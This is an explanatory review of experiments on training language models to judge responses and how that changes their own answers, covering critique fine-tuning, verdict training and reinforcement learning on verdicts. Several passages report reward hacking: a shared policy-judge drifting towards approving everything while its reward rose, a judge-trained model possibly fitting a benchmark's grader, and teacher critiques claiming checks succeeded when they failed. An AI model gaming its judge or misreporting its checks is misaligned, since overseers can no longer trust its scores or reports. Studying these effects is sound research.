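# How training a language model to evaluate responses changes the way it responds

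## One model that answers and judges

A large language model can use the same weights to answer prompts and to evaluate answers written by itself or another model. Several developers now train a single model to do both. Training a model to evaluate may change the accuracy, length and honesty of its own answers. It may also change how sycophantic they are, meaning how far they depart from the truth to tell a user or grader what that person seems to want to hear. Most experiments on this question use mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer, and most measure accuracy and length. There is little evidence on honesty and sycophancy.

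*VeriThinker* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained three reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, to judge whether solutions were correct. The training set held about 340,000 pairs of a question and a worked solution. The models learned to respond to a correct solution with a fixed sentence beginning "Yes, I'm sure", and to a faulty one with another beginning "No, I think". The training included no practice at solving problems and did not reward short solutions, yet the models afterwards wrote shorter solutions to ordinary mathematics problems. On MATH500, a standard test set, the seven-billion-parameter model's average solution fell from 3,791 tokens (word fragments) to 2,125, while its accuracy rose from 94.0% to 94.8%. Across three test sets, the three models wrote 24% to 34% less, and their average accuracy rose by 0.4 to 3.1 points.

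### Two roles, one set of weights

When a model with weights θ answers a prompt x, it produces a response y with probability π_θ(y | x). This distribution over responses is the *policy*. Manning's *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook chapter, uses the word more loosely, for whatever model is in training. When one model trains both to answer and to judge, we need the narrower sense to ask whether practice at judging has changed the policy.

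When the same model judges, its input is longer because it contains the original prompt, a response to it, and an instruction to evaluate that response. The output is an evaluation. The network has no switch between the two roles and no separate judging part. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that trains one model as both "player" and "referee". Its judging prompt contains a statement that the model is a skilled expert at scoring responses, the question and candidate responses set between markers, and a request for a list of scores. If the prompt contains only the question, the same weights produce an answer to it.

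Because the same model answers and judges, a training step on a judging example adjusts the weights that also produce its answers. The answers may not change noticeably, and only experiments can show whether they do and in which direction.

### What a judging model learns to write

*Evaluator training* is any training in which the model receives a response and learns to score, compare, verify or critique it. To illustrate these forms, suppose a shop takes 20% off a £50 coat and then a further 10% off the reduced price, and the question is what the coat costs. Response A correctly gives £40 after the first discount and £36 after the second. Response B wrongly adds the two discounts together, takes 30% off, and gives £35.

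If the task is scoring, the model might read Response B and learn to write "2 out of 5". *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used a five-point scale, with points for qualities such as relevance and clarity and a short justification before the total. If the task is a pairwise choice, the model reads both responses and learns to write "A". *V1* (2026), a study of code generation, combined the two by having the model read two solutions side by side and give each a score from 1 to 10. The simplest task is verification, where the model reads Response B and learns to write "incorrect". For prompts with several requirements, *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) used a checklist with a yes or no for each item, and the reward was the fraction of yeses.

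A *verdict* is the short final output of an evaluation, such as a score, a choice between two responses, or a judgment of correct or incorrect. A *critique* is a written analysis of a response's faults and merits, and it may end in a verdict. A critique of Response B could read: "This adds the percentages, but the second discount applies to the reduced price of £40, so the coat costs £36." The critic model in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) wrote more structured critiques, quoting passages from the answer and attaching comments on possible problems.

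The verdict "incorrect" gives the model one bit of information about the coat problem. The critique gives it the method and the right answer.

### How the training works

Three training methods recur in this research. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath et al., 2024) shows that all three raise or lower the probability of each token in a piece of text. They differ in where the text comes from and in how much they change each probability.

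*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to reproduce supplied target texts by raising the probability of every target token, with equal weight on each. The VeriThinker experiment used SFT with one of two sentences as each target, while other experiments use long critiques.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) works on pairs. For a prompt x it takes a preferred response y⁺ and a dispreferred one y⁻, and it minimizes

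−log σ( β log [π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] ),

where π_ref is a frozen reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how closely the model keeps to that reference. In words, DPO makes the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred one less likely, relative to where the model began, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. The pair can consist of two answers to a question. It can equally consist of two evaluations of one answer, a sound one and a poor one.

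*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) needs no target text. The model writes its own outputs, and a program rewards each one according to whether it matches a known answer. Much of this work uses an algorithm named GRPO, which makes rewards relative to a group. The model writes several outputs for one prompt, and each output's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model tries the coat problem four times and succeeds once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training raises the probability of every token in the successful attempt and lowers the probability of every token in the failures. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, the advantages are zero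 and that prompt contributes nothing to training.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how RLVR can train a model to judge with almost no changes. When the model trains to answer, the input is a problem and the reference is its solution. When it trains to judge, the input also includes a candidate solution, and the reference is a label for whether that candidate is correct. A model usually reasons for a while before it gives its verdict, and GRPO applies the same advantage to every token of the output. Rewarding a correct verdict therefore also strengthens the reasoning that led to it, which SFT on a fixed sentence does not do. That reasoning may look much like solving the problem.

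### A frozen judge or a shared one

The judge is usually a separate model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a *reward model* to predict those preferences. They then freeze the reward model and use its scores to train the policy, the model that answers. The standard version needs a lot of memory because it holds four models at once, by Wang and colleagues' count.

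A frozen judge also becomes outdated as training proceeds, because the policy starts to write responses unlike those the judge was trained on. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, warns that the judge's scores can then become miscalibrated or easier to exploit. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) attributes misaligned rewards to the same drift. Lu and colleagues describe a "competence mismatch" between a policy that improves and a judge that doesn't.

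Using one model for both roles could fix both problems, because there is no second model to train and run, and the judge changes along with the policy. Dash and colleagues add that a developer can do this even when no stronger model is available to act as judge. Developers of large production systems have also used this approach. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a training stage in which the network that writes the answers also serves as the reward model for tasks that are hard to check automatically.

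A model's verdicts on its own answers can help it choose among them, but mainly on problems where those answers vary. The same weights produce and grade each answer, so the grade could repeat the original mistake. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of picking an answer from a model's many attempts at a problem, a majority vote among the attempts and the model's own verdicts on the leading candidates. The verdicts did better where the attempts disagreed most, by a margin that peaked above 5%. Their advantage was close to zero at moderate levels of agreement and vanished where the attempts largely agreed.

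When the same model answers and judges, getting better at answering does not guarantee that it gets better at judging. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained three small models solely to solve mathematics problems and then had them judge another model's solutions. Judging accuracy rose by 4.4 points in the largest model, stayed about level in the smallest (up 0.4), and fell by 4.6 points in the middle one. These models had at most seven billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. A developer who wants the model's judging to improve too has to train it on judging as well, which is how evaluator training becomes part of building a model whose main job is to answer.

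Sharing also gives up the main advantage of a frozen judge, which is that the policy cannot tamper with it. Dash and colleagues point out that against a fixed verifier, a policy can raise its reward only by writing responses that the verifier already scores highly. A shared model can also raise its reward by becoming a more lenient judge. When they trained a model on its own verdicts with no safeguards, its score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following that a program can mark, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps, even as the measured reward improved. This is consistent with the judge having drifted towards approving everything.

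Whether one model both answers and judges also affects what a study can show. The critic in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* started from the same checkpoint as the version of ChatGPT used in that work, but the two were separate models from then on, so practice at critique changed only the critic's weights. Such results can show that models learn to judge well, but not how learning to judge changes a model's own answers.

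### Three routes from judging to answering

Evaluator training can reach a model's answers by three routes, and a single experiment may open all of them at once.

*Direct spillover* is a change in a model's answers caused by training it on judging examples, which updates the same weights it uses to answer. The VeriThinker result is a fairly clean case, because the targets were two stock sentences and the verdicts never served as rewards. When Chen, Ma and colleagues kept the prompts but assigned the two sentences at random, the model's solutions did not get shorter. This suggests that the original shortening did not come simply from training on short outputs, or from imitating the solutions in the prompts, which contained no self-checking. When they swapped the sentences, so that "yes" went with faulty solutions, the model's own solutions shortened much as before. The effect seems to have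 come from practice at telling good solutions from bad ones, regardless of which sentence marked which.

Their explanation is that a reasoning model constantly judges its own work, deciding after each stretch whether to move on or go back and check, so better judgment should mean fewer needless checks. In a test on 50 problems, the trained model was much less likely than the original to write "Wait", the usual sign of a recheck, after a correct partial solution, and about 1% more likely to write it after one with a planted error. The explanation also implies that training should do little to shorten the responses of models that never reread their work at length. In three such models, the change in the length of MATH500 solutions ranged from a 12% fall to a 4% rise. Both results fit the explanation, though 50 problems is a small sample for the first test.

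In the *reward route*, the model's verdicts become rewards for its own answers, so the answers shift towards whatever the verdicts favour. If the judge favours long responses, the responses will get longer. This route does not depend on shared weights, since a frozen copy of the same judge would initially give the same rewards and shift the answers in the same direction. When the weights are shared, the judge can also change during training.

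*Teacher content* is knowledge or style that a model picks up from critiques written by a stronger model. The earlier critique of Response B, for example, contains a correct solution to the coat problem, so a model trained to reproduce the critique is also trained on the solution. A few hundred thousand such critiques can teach a lot of mathematics. If the model then solves more problems, it may have learned from the solutions and gained nothing from judging. Training on ordinary worked answers from the same teacher might have worked as well.

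These distinctions help a developer decide what to change if a model's answers get worse after it is trained to judge. If spillover is the cause, moving the judge into separate weights should fix the problem. If the reward route is the cause, a separate judge with the same preferences would do the same damage. If the model has picked up a teacher's bad habits, the developer needs different critiques.

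An experiment can block the routes one at a time, for example by keeping verdicts out of the rewards or by training on bare verdicts, without a teacher's prose. It also needs a *generation-only control*, a copy of the model that receives the same amount of training on answering alone, because further training of almost any kind can change how a model writes. The VeriThinker experiment blocked the reward route and teacher content but had no such control. It compared its trained models with the untouched models, with simpler ways of cutting length, and with copies trained to imitate short solutions, which became about as brief but lost accuracy. The results give good reason to think that practice at judging can by itself shorten a reasoning model's answers. The experiment did not test whether the same effort spent on ordinary problem-solving would have served the model better.

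## Supervised training on critiques and judgments

The VeriThinker models learned to write one of two stock sentences. Other supervised methods train the model to write far longer outputs, usually full critiques written by a stronger model. Models trained this way often become better at solving problems, but it is hard to say why, because they learn about the problems from the critiques as well as learning how to judge.

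### Critique fine-tuning

In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) used a stronger model, the *teacher*, to write a critique c of an existing response y to a question x. The response may be wrong. The model in training receives the question and the response and learns by SFT to reproduce the critique, so training raises log π_θ(c | x, y). For the coat problem, the input would be the question and Response B, and the target would be the critique explaining that the second discount applies to £40. At test time the model answers new questions, although it was fine-tuned only to write critiques.

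The questions came from WebInstruct, a dataset collected from educational and quiz websites, about 65% of it mathematics. Its answers are unreliable. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote critiques of 50,000 of them and judged about 56% correct. Wang, Yue and Chen trained three base models on these critiques. Each model had seven billion parameters and had not been trained to follow instructions. For comparison, they trained other copies of each model on 50,000 answers of a single kind: original WebInstruct answers, WebInstruct answers that GPT-4o had judged correct, or answers that GPT-4o wrote itself. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on six mathematics benchmarks.

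| Training text | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| Original answers | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Answers GPT-4o judged correct | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o's own answers | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o's critiques | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

Training on critiques beat training on the best set of answers by 3.5, 10.4 and 6.7 points. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's lead came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, where the critique-trained model scored 16.6 points higher than the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it scored slightly lower than before training. Another of the six tests has only 30 questions, so one question changes the score by 3.3 points. Still, the critique-trained model matched or beat every copy trained on answers on every benchmark, which is hard to attribute to chance.

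The result also held under several changes to the data. When GPT-4o critiqued Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own solutions instead of the web answers, the average was 55.1%. Training on critiques of two other mathematics datasets gave about 53%, compared with 37.5% and 47.3% for training on the answers in those datasets. Adding ordinary answer training did not help. The model scored 54.8% when trained on a mixture of the critiques and 50,000 high-quality worked answers, and 51.6% when trained on the worked answers after the critiques.

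The critique-trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed some improvement outside mathematics. Its score on MT-Bench, where another model grades answers to open-ended questions out of ten, rose from 4.79 before training to 6.49. The copy trained on GPT-4o's answers reached 5.38.

Wang, Yue and Chen found that a model trained with critique fine-tuning did slightly better when it answered directly than when it critiqued its own drafts, so the benefit of the training was already present in its first answer. They tested two forms of self-critique. In one, the model solved a problem, critiqued its solution and corrected it in a single output. In the other, a separate critique could send the model back for a new attempt, up to eight times. With a little randomness in the sampling, direct answers scored 78.8% on the MATH benchmark, while the two methods scored 77.2% and 77.9%, respectively. In its critiques,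 the model missed real errors and rejected correct solutions.

### How much the teacher contributes

These gains could come from information in the critiques written by the teacher model, GPT-4o. It was asked only for a brief explanation and a verdict, but it sometimes also gave the right answer. For example, when a student wrote that mitosis produces eggs and sperm, GPT-4o named meiosis as the correct process.

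The copies trained on GPT-4o's own answers are the best control because they had the same teacher and the same questions. They did worse than the critique-trained models in all three cases, so access to GPT-4o's knowledge cannot fully explain the difference. The length of the critiques cannot fully explain it either, since training on critiques about as long as the ordinary answers still gave 55.2%, compared with 50.4% for training on GPT-4o's answers. Training on critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini gave 52.0%, slightly more than training on GPT-4o's answers but 5.1 points less than training on GPT-4o's critiques, so the content of the critiques mattered as well as their format.

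Two problems remain with this control. First, Qwen2.5-7B got slightly worse after training on GPT-4o's answers, so some of the gap between training on critiques and training on answers may be due to harm from the answers. Second, critiques contain information from the teacher that worked solutions lack, such as why a tempting step fails. A better control would show the model the same question and flawed response but train it to produce a corrected solution, with no evaluation. If that worked equally well, evaluation would not be the cause of the improvement. Wang, Yue and Chen did not run this comparison.

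A later experiment limited how much mathematics a teacher model could pass on. Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*, built a training set from one problem about the pressure of wind on a sail. Ten open models each wrote ten solutions, seven commercial models critiqued every solution, and 600 critiques remained after filtering. Training on these critiques raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 27.3% to 42.2%. Training it instead on 600 correct solutions to the same problem, written by the same seven commercial models, lowered the average to 22.9%. Training on answers to about 40,000 different problems raised it to only 28.9%.

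One problem about sails cannot teach a model much mathematics, so the gain probably did not come from new facts. The teachers could still have passed on a habit of working carefully through each step, especially since their instructions asked for a correct solution whenever the student was wrong. The control is also weaker than it looks, because its 600 targets all reach the same answer to one problem, while the critiques respond to a hundred different attempts. Variety clearly helped, since critiques of solutions from a single model gave at most 38.7%.

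The size of these gains may also depend on the baseline evaluation and the model family. Wang, Nie and colleagues cite a more careful evaluation that put Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting score at 32.2%, which would reduce its improvement from 14.9 points to 10.0. They also cite work in which random or incorrect rewards substantially improved Qwen2.5-Math models but did not help other model families. The Qwen models may have latent ability that many kinds of training can bring out. The one Llama model in the experiment, with three billion parameters, gained only 4.2 points.

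The teacher models that write training critiques also make mistakes. Wang, Yue and Chen inspected 50 of GPT-4o's critiques and found inaccuracies in about 20%. A sample critique in Wang, Nie and colleagues' paper marks a wind speed of 12 miles per hour as correct, when the correct figure is about 12.7. Its verification step gives 1728 × 4 / 256 as 32, but the result is 27. A model trained on this text practises reporting that a check succeeded when it failed. Neither experiment tested whether such practice makes a model's own answers less honest.

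### Self-written critiques and bare verdicts

The most direct way to train a model on critiques without a stronger teacher is to have the model write its own. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, had each reasoning model solve mathematics problems and critique its solutions, then trained it only on the critiques that arrived at the known correct answer. As a generation-only control, they trained a second copy of each model on the same number of its own correct solutions.

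Training the seven-billion-parameter model on critiques it had written raised its average on four mathematics and science tests from 58.5% to 61.7%, while training it on its own solutions raised the average to 59.1%. The fourteen-billion-parameter model improved from 68.1% to 69.8% with critiques and to 68.6% with solutions. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters barely changed after critique training. The 61.7% figure slightly overstates the benefit of critiques because it is the best result from seven mixtures of critiques, all scored on those same tests. The other six mixtures scored between 60.2% and 60.8%, still above the 59.1% from training on solutions, so critiques do seem to have a small advantage.

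This advantage cannot come from a stronger model's knowledge, but it might not come from judging either. To pass the filter, a critique of a wrong solution must reach the correct one, so the model also practises solving a problem after seeing a failed attempt. Training only on critiques of wrong solutions gave 60.8%, most of the benefit.

Wang, Song and colleagues also compared several kinds of training text on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 hard problems. They started from a model that Chen, Ma and colleagues had also used for VeriThinker, so the results are comparable, although the two groups measured slightly different starting scores. DeepSeek-R1, the stronger teacher, is a large reasoning model. All figures are percentages.

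| Training text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's critiques of WebInstruct answers | 55.6 | 44.8 |
| The model's own solutions | 55.6 | 57.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 55.6 | 59.2 |
| The model's own critiques | 55.6 | 60.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1's critiques | 55.6 | 60.2 |
| One-sentence verdicts (VeriThinker) | 54.1 | 56.5 |

On a test this small, gaps of one or two points mean little. Training on critiques from the stronger teacher, DeepSeek-R1, gave no better average accuracy than training on the model's own, but it did seem to produce a better critic. When the trained models critiqued and corrected another model's solutions to the same problems, the share of correct answers rose from 23.3% to 40.0% for the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's critiques and to 33.3% for the one trained on its own, a difference of two problems.

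The data that had improved three base models caused a large loss, 10.8 points, in a model that already reasoned at length (top row). Wang, Song and colleagues attribute this to the short style of GPT-4o's critiques. Wang, Nie and colleagues report mixed results from applying their one-problem method to strong reasoning models. Critique fine-tuning in its original form therefore seems to suit models that have had little other training, and the early gains may not carry over to current reasoning models.

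Short targets alone cannot explain the damage, because VeriThinker's were even shorter. A stock sentence contains no reasoning, so training on it may not change the model's style of reasoning, whereas a short critique demonstrates a different style. For VeriThinker, Chen, Ma and colleagues also trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA), which they credit with limiting how much the model forgets. Either difference could explain why the results diverged.

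VeriThinker used no teacher content, because small open models wrote the solutions and a program labelled each one by comparing its final answer with the known answer. Single-word verdicts worked about as well as the stock sentences, even when the words were "North" and "South". Accuracy fell in three of the nine combinations of model and test, by at most 0.7 points. The method failed on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, which could not shorten its reasoning without losing accuracy.

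In the three models that do not reason at length, the same verdict training raised MATH500 accuracy by 1.6 to 3.2 points. These gains are much smaller than those from GPT-4o's critiques, but the starting models differ too much for a fair comparison. Practice at judging may help a little by itself, though this is uncertain because the experiment had no generation-only control.

### Models trained mainly as judges

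A few developers who train models mainly to evaluate responses have also checked how well those models still answer ordinary questions. In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) built RISE-Judge from a 32-billion-parameter base model. They first used SFT to train it to reproduce GPT-4o's step-by-step comparisons of two responses. They then used DPO on pairs of the model's own judgments, where the preferred judgment picked the response that the dataset marked as better. About a fifth of the training data was ordinary conversation, included to keep the model from forgetting how to answer.

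RISE-Judge averaged 83.4% on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and chat, against 83.1% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the standard assistant built from the same base model. This does not support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that judge training improves general ability, because it compares two kinds of training without a score for the base model or for a copy trained only on the conversational data. The base model might have scored nearly as well, or the conversational data might account for much of RISE-Judge's score.

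Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) reported less favourable results in *CompassJudger-2*. RISE-Judge scored 62.9% on the instruction-following test IFEval, where Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 79.9%. At seven billion parameters, the scores were 44.2% and 73.2%. RISE-Judge may have lacked this skill from the start, rather than losing it through judge training, because it started from the base model and never received the Instruct model's training in following instructions.

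CompassJudger-2 offers a better before-and-after comparison because Zhang and colleagues started with models already trained as assistants. They trained these models on general instruction data and on judgments by a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, keeping only the judgments that matched known labels.

| Test | 7B before | 7B after | 32B before | 32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 55.4 | 52.6 | 68.9 | 69.2 |
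| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 34.9 | 39.4 | 42.9 | 50.5 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 6.7 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 12.6 | 14.4 | 30.5 | 25.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 73.2 | 74.5 | 79.9 | 79.5 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 47.9 | 53.5 | 70.2 | 83.3 |

The models kept most of their abilities and improved at some, although the larger model lost 5.4 points in programming. The general data appears to have helped considerably in preserving these abilities. When Zhang and colleagues left it out, general scores fell while judging barely changed. When they instead left out judgments selected for matching known labels, scores on GPQA Diamond and Arena-Hard fell, so the judging data seems to have contributed to the gains on those benchmarks. Since a larger model wrote the judgments, that contribution could again come from the teacher's content.

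CompassJudger-2 may have scored higher on Arena-Hard because it learned which answers the grader scores highly, rather than because its answers improved. Another model grades the answers on that test, and the judging data for CompassJudger-2 included instructions taken from Arena-Hard's own grading prompts, so it had practised applying those criteria before it was tested. To tell the two explanations apart, an experiment would have to examine how the answers changed, including their tone, how confidently they make doubtful claims, and whether the model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. None of the experiments on critique fine-tuning, VeriThinker or these judge models measured tone, honesty or sycophancy.

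## Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone

In most of the supervised experiments, it was hard to separate the effects of practice at judging from the effects of copying a teacher's critiques. Reinforcement learning removes the teacher's text. The model writes its own analysis of a solution and gives a verdict, and a program rewards it if the verdict is right. The model is not rewarded for its answers to ordinary problems during training, so if those answers change, the change must have come through the shared weights. This is therefore the cleanest available test of direct spillover.

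### Models trained to judge their own solutions

Chen, Wang and colleagues, who found that practice at solving problems did little to improve judging, also ran the reverse experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters only to judge their own solutions, then tested how well the models solved problems.

At each training step, the current model writes eight solutions to each of 128 mathematics problems. A program compares the final answers with the known ones and labels each solution correct or incorrect. A filter discards malformed and overlong solutions, along with every problem that the model got wrong all eight times. It then picks 128 of the remaining solutions, covering many different problems, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. If most were wrong, the model could earn a high reward by always answering "incorrect". The model judges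 each selected solution eight times, and GRPO rewards only the verdicts that match the labels, not the solutions themselves. Training lasts 1,000 steps.

As a generation-only control, Chen, Wang and colleagues trained another copy of each model for the same number of steps, rewarding it only for correct solutions. The table gives averages over six mathematics tests.

| Model size | Accuracy, trained to solve (%) | Accuracy, trained to judge (%) | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to judge |
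|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2 | 21.7 | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5 | 29.5 | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 38.4 | 4,458 | 1,152 |

The models trained only to judge answers solved about as many problems as the models trained to solve problems. The gaps were larger on individual tests than on average. At seven billion parameters, the judge-trained model scored 3.8 points higher than the solver-trained model on MATH500 and 6.4 points lower on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems.

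However, the control may have been weak. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem it fails on all eight attempts, and small models probably failed many of the harder problems every time. The judging copy trained on a filtered, balanced selection from 1,024 labelled solutions, so it may have wasted fewer updates. Chen, Wang and colleagues also capped outputs at 10,240 tokens, which may have hurt the solving copy. The largest solving copy averaged 7,053 tokens on AIME 2024, so if the cap also applied during testing, some of its solutions were probably cut off before they reached an answer.

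To tell whether judging practice improved the models at all, we need the untrained models' scores, because matching a weak control would not prove it. Chen, Wang and colleagues give these scores as numbers only for the smallest model, and only for majority votes over many attempts. Judging practice raised that model's score from 52.2% to 55.2% on MATH500, from 22.4% to 25.8% on OlympiadBench and from 14.3% to 16.2% on Minerva, and left its AIME 2025 score unchanged. Solving practice raised the first three scores by one or two points each. Judging practice therefore seems to have helped this model a little.

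Chen, Wang and colleagues think judge training taught the models to notice mistakes in their own working. To test this, they collected the untrained seven-billion-parameter model's solutions to 1,545 problems and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrite them as partial solutions with planted mistakes. Each model then had to continue these partial solutions. The judge-trained model reached the right answer much more often than the untrained model, while the copy trained to solve problems did barely better than the untrained model.

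General ability is unlikely to explain this gap, because the two trained models were about equally good at ordinary problems. But a model can succeed by ignoring the corrupted start and solving the problem from scratch, and the success rate does not distinguish that from finding the mistake. The judging copy had also spent 1,000 steps reading flawed solutions in its prompts, so the test suited it better than it suited the solving copy.

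### Shorter than what?

Chen, Wang and colleagues say that practice at judging makes a model's reasoning more efficient. Their largest judge-trained model used about a quarter as many tokens as the copy trained to solve problems. They attribute this to fewer needless checks, as Chen, Ma and colleagues did for VeriThinker.

But the solving copy is the wrong baseline for this claim. Rewarding correct answers often makes models write more, so the judging copy's answers could be far shorter than the solving copy's and still be no shorter than they were before training. Chen, Wang and colleagues' table of lengths leaves out the untrained models, and they plot length during training for only the smallest model on one test. These models also seem to have had little to cut, since Qwen2.5-Instruct models do not normally reason at length. After judging practice, the largest averaged 783 tokens on MATH500,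 while VeriThinker's reasoning model of the same size still used more than twice as many after its solutions had shrunk. The judging copy may therefore have written less than the solving copy only because its training did not lengthen its answers.

Duo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeRLVR*, provide the missing baseline for a different model. They started with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, and first gave it SFT on worked reasoning. For each mathematics problem, they collected 16 solutions, half from this model and half from MiMo-7B, a smaller reasoning model, and kept equal numbers of right and wrong ones. The judge read only the final write-up of a solution, not the long working before it. It then reasoned about the solution and ended with a 1 for correct or a 0 for incorrect, and only that verdict determined the reward.

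Their main method follows this judging stage with ordinary training on solving, but they also tested a copy trained only to judge. The table compares that copy with the starting model and with a copy trained only to solve. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, then average length in thousands of tokens.

| Test | Starting model | Judging only | Solving only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 85.7 / 20.8 | 87.0 / 22.4 | 86.3 / 21.8 |
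| AIME 2025 | 74.1 / 26.8 | 76.3 / 28.5 | 77.0 / 27.2 |
| MATH500 | 97.4 / 6.7 | 97.2 / 7.4 | 98.0 / 6.8 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 57.1 / 24.9 | 61.5 / 17.9 | 60.8 / 26.9 |
| BeyondAIME | 55.5 / 33.8 | 57.3 / 35.8 | 58.3 / 34.3 |
| Average | 74.0 / 22.6 | 75.9 / 22.4 | 76.1 / 23.4 |

Judging practice raised average accuracy by 1.9 points, almost as much as solving practice did. Average solution length barely changed, because a 28% decrease on the HMMT competition offset increases of between 6% and 10% on the other four tests. Without HMMT, the accuracy gain falls to 1.3 points.

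Duo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that judging alone makes answers substantially longer, but they compare against the finished two-stage model, whose answers average only 14.8 thousand tokens. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude the opposite after comparing their judge-trained models with copies trained to solve problems, which write long answers. Neither group compares a model with itself before judging practice, so their conclusions do not really conflict. Both results would make sense if reinforcement learning on verdicts had little overall effect on the length of mathematical solutions. The Qwen3 figures support this directly, but it remains a guess for the Qwen2.5 models.

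The VeriThinker result is harder to reconcile with this, because those models wrote less after training. But they learned to give one-sentence verdicts, whereas reinforcement learning also strengthens the reasoning that leads to a verdict. Practice at long judgments may cancel any tendency towards brevity that comes from judging better, but nobody has compared the two methods on the same model.

Outside mathematics, the judge-trained Qwen3 model did better than the solving copy. Its average score on five tests of science, general knowledge, programming, logic and instruction-following rose from 74.5% to 77.8%, while the solving copy's fell to 73.7%. The change in the judge-trained model's answer length varied by test. Its answers shrank from 12,000 to 7,900 tokens on GPQA Diamond, the science test, and roughly halved in length on MMLU-Redux, the general-knowledge test, but grew from 3,200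 to 4,200 tokens on IFEval, the instruction-following test.

### Evidence of a change in style

Duo and colleagues also argue that the judging stage changed the model's style of writing. Their evidence is *perplexity*, which measures how unlikely a model finds a text. For an output of T tokens written in response to a prompt x, the perplexity under the starting model is

exp( −(1/T) Σ log π_start(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}) ),

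where the sum runs over the tokens y_t. A rise means that the trained model is writing things that the starting model would have been less likely to write. Duo and colleagues sampled ten outputs at each training step. The perplexity of the solving copy's outputs stayed roughly flat, while that of the judging copy's outputs rose noticeably.

The paper does not say whether the judging copy's outputs were solutions or judgments. Judgments would have been the easiest to sample, because the model was already writing them for its training. If the outputs were judgments, the rise in perplexity shows that the model had begun to judge differently, as the training intended, but it is not direct evidence about the model's answers. The comparison with the solving copy would also be unfair, because it would set judgments against solutions. The judging prompt asks for a concise analysis, and terse text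 is often harder to predict, so perplexity could have risen just because the judgments became terser.

If the samples were solutions, the evidence would be relevant but vague, because perplexity could rise from new vocabulary, a different layout or more mistakes. Duo and colleagues also found that words such as "but" and "wait" became rarer. However, they counted these words during the later stage, when the model was rewarded for solving problems, so the decline cannot be attributed to judging alone. A better test would compare the model's solutions to the same ordinary problems before and after the judging stage.

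### Judging answers about images

The largest set of before-and-after scores comes from vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 40,000 comparisons. Each contained an image, a question about it and two responses from other models, with a person or a GPT model labelling one response as better or the two as equally good. The dataset also included GPT's written reasons for its preferences, but the researchers removed these so that the model would have to reason for itself. The labels can pass on a labeller's preferences but very little other information.

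The reward was 0.9 times a score for matching the label plus 0.1 times a score for format, which required the model to mark off its reasoning and put its verdict in a box. To find out how much the format mattered, Wang, Li and colleagues trained another copy on the same data with the format reward alone. They also tested ThinkLite-VL-7B, which was trained from the same starting point on 70,000 examples to answer questions. The table gives average scores, with every model prompted to reason before answering. The bottom row averages the individual tests, excluding two tests of judging.

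| Tests | Starting model | Format reward only | Trained to judge | Trained to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions about images (7) | 57.4 | 57.4 | 60.7 | 60.2 |
| Reasoning about images (9) | 43.2 | 43.9 | 45.8 | 46.9 |
| Charts and diagrams (4) | 72.9 | 73.0 | 74.5 | 75.2 |
| Video (2) | 49.3 | 49.5 | 53.2 | 51.5 |
| All 22 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 56.4 | 56.7 |

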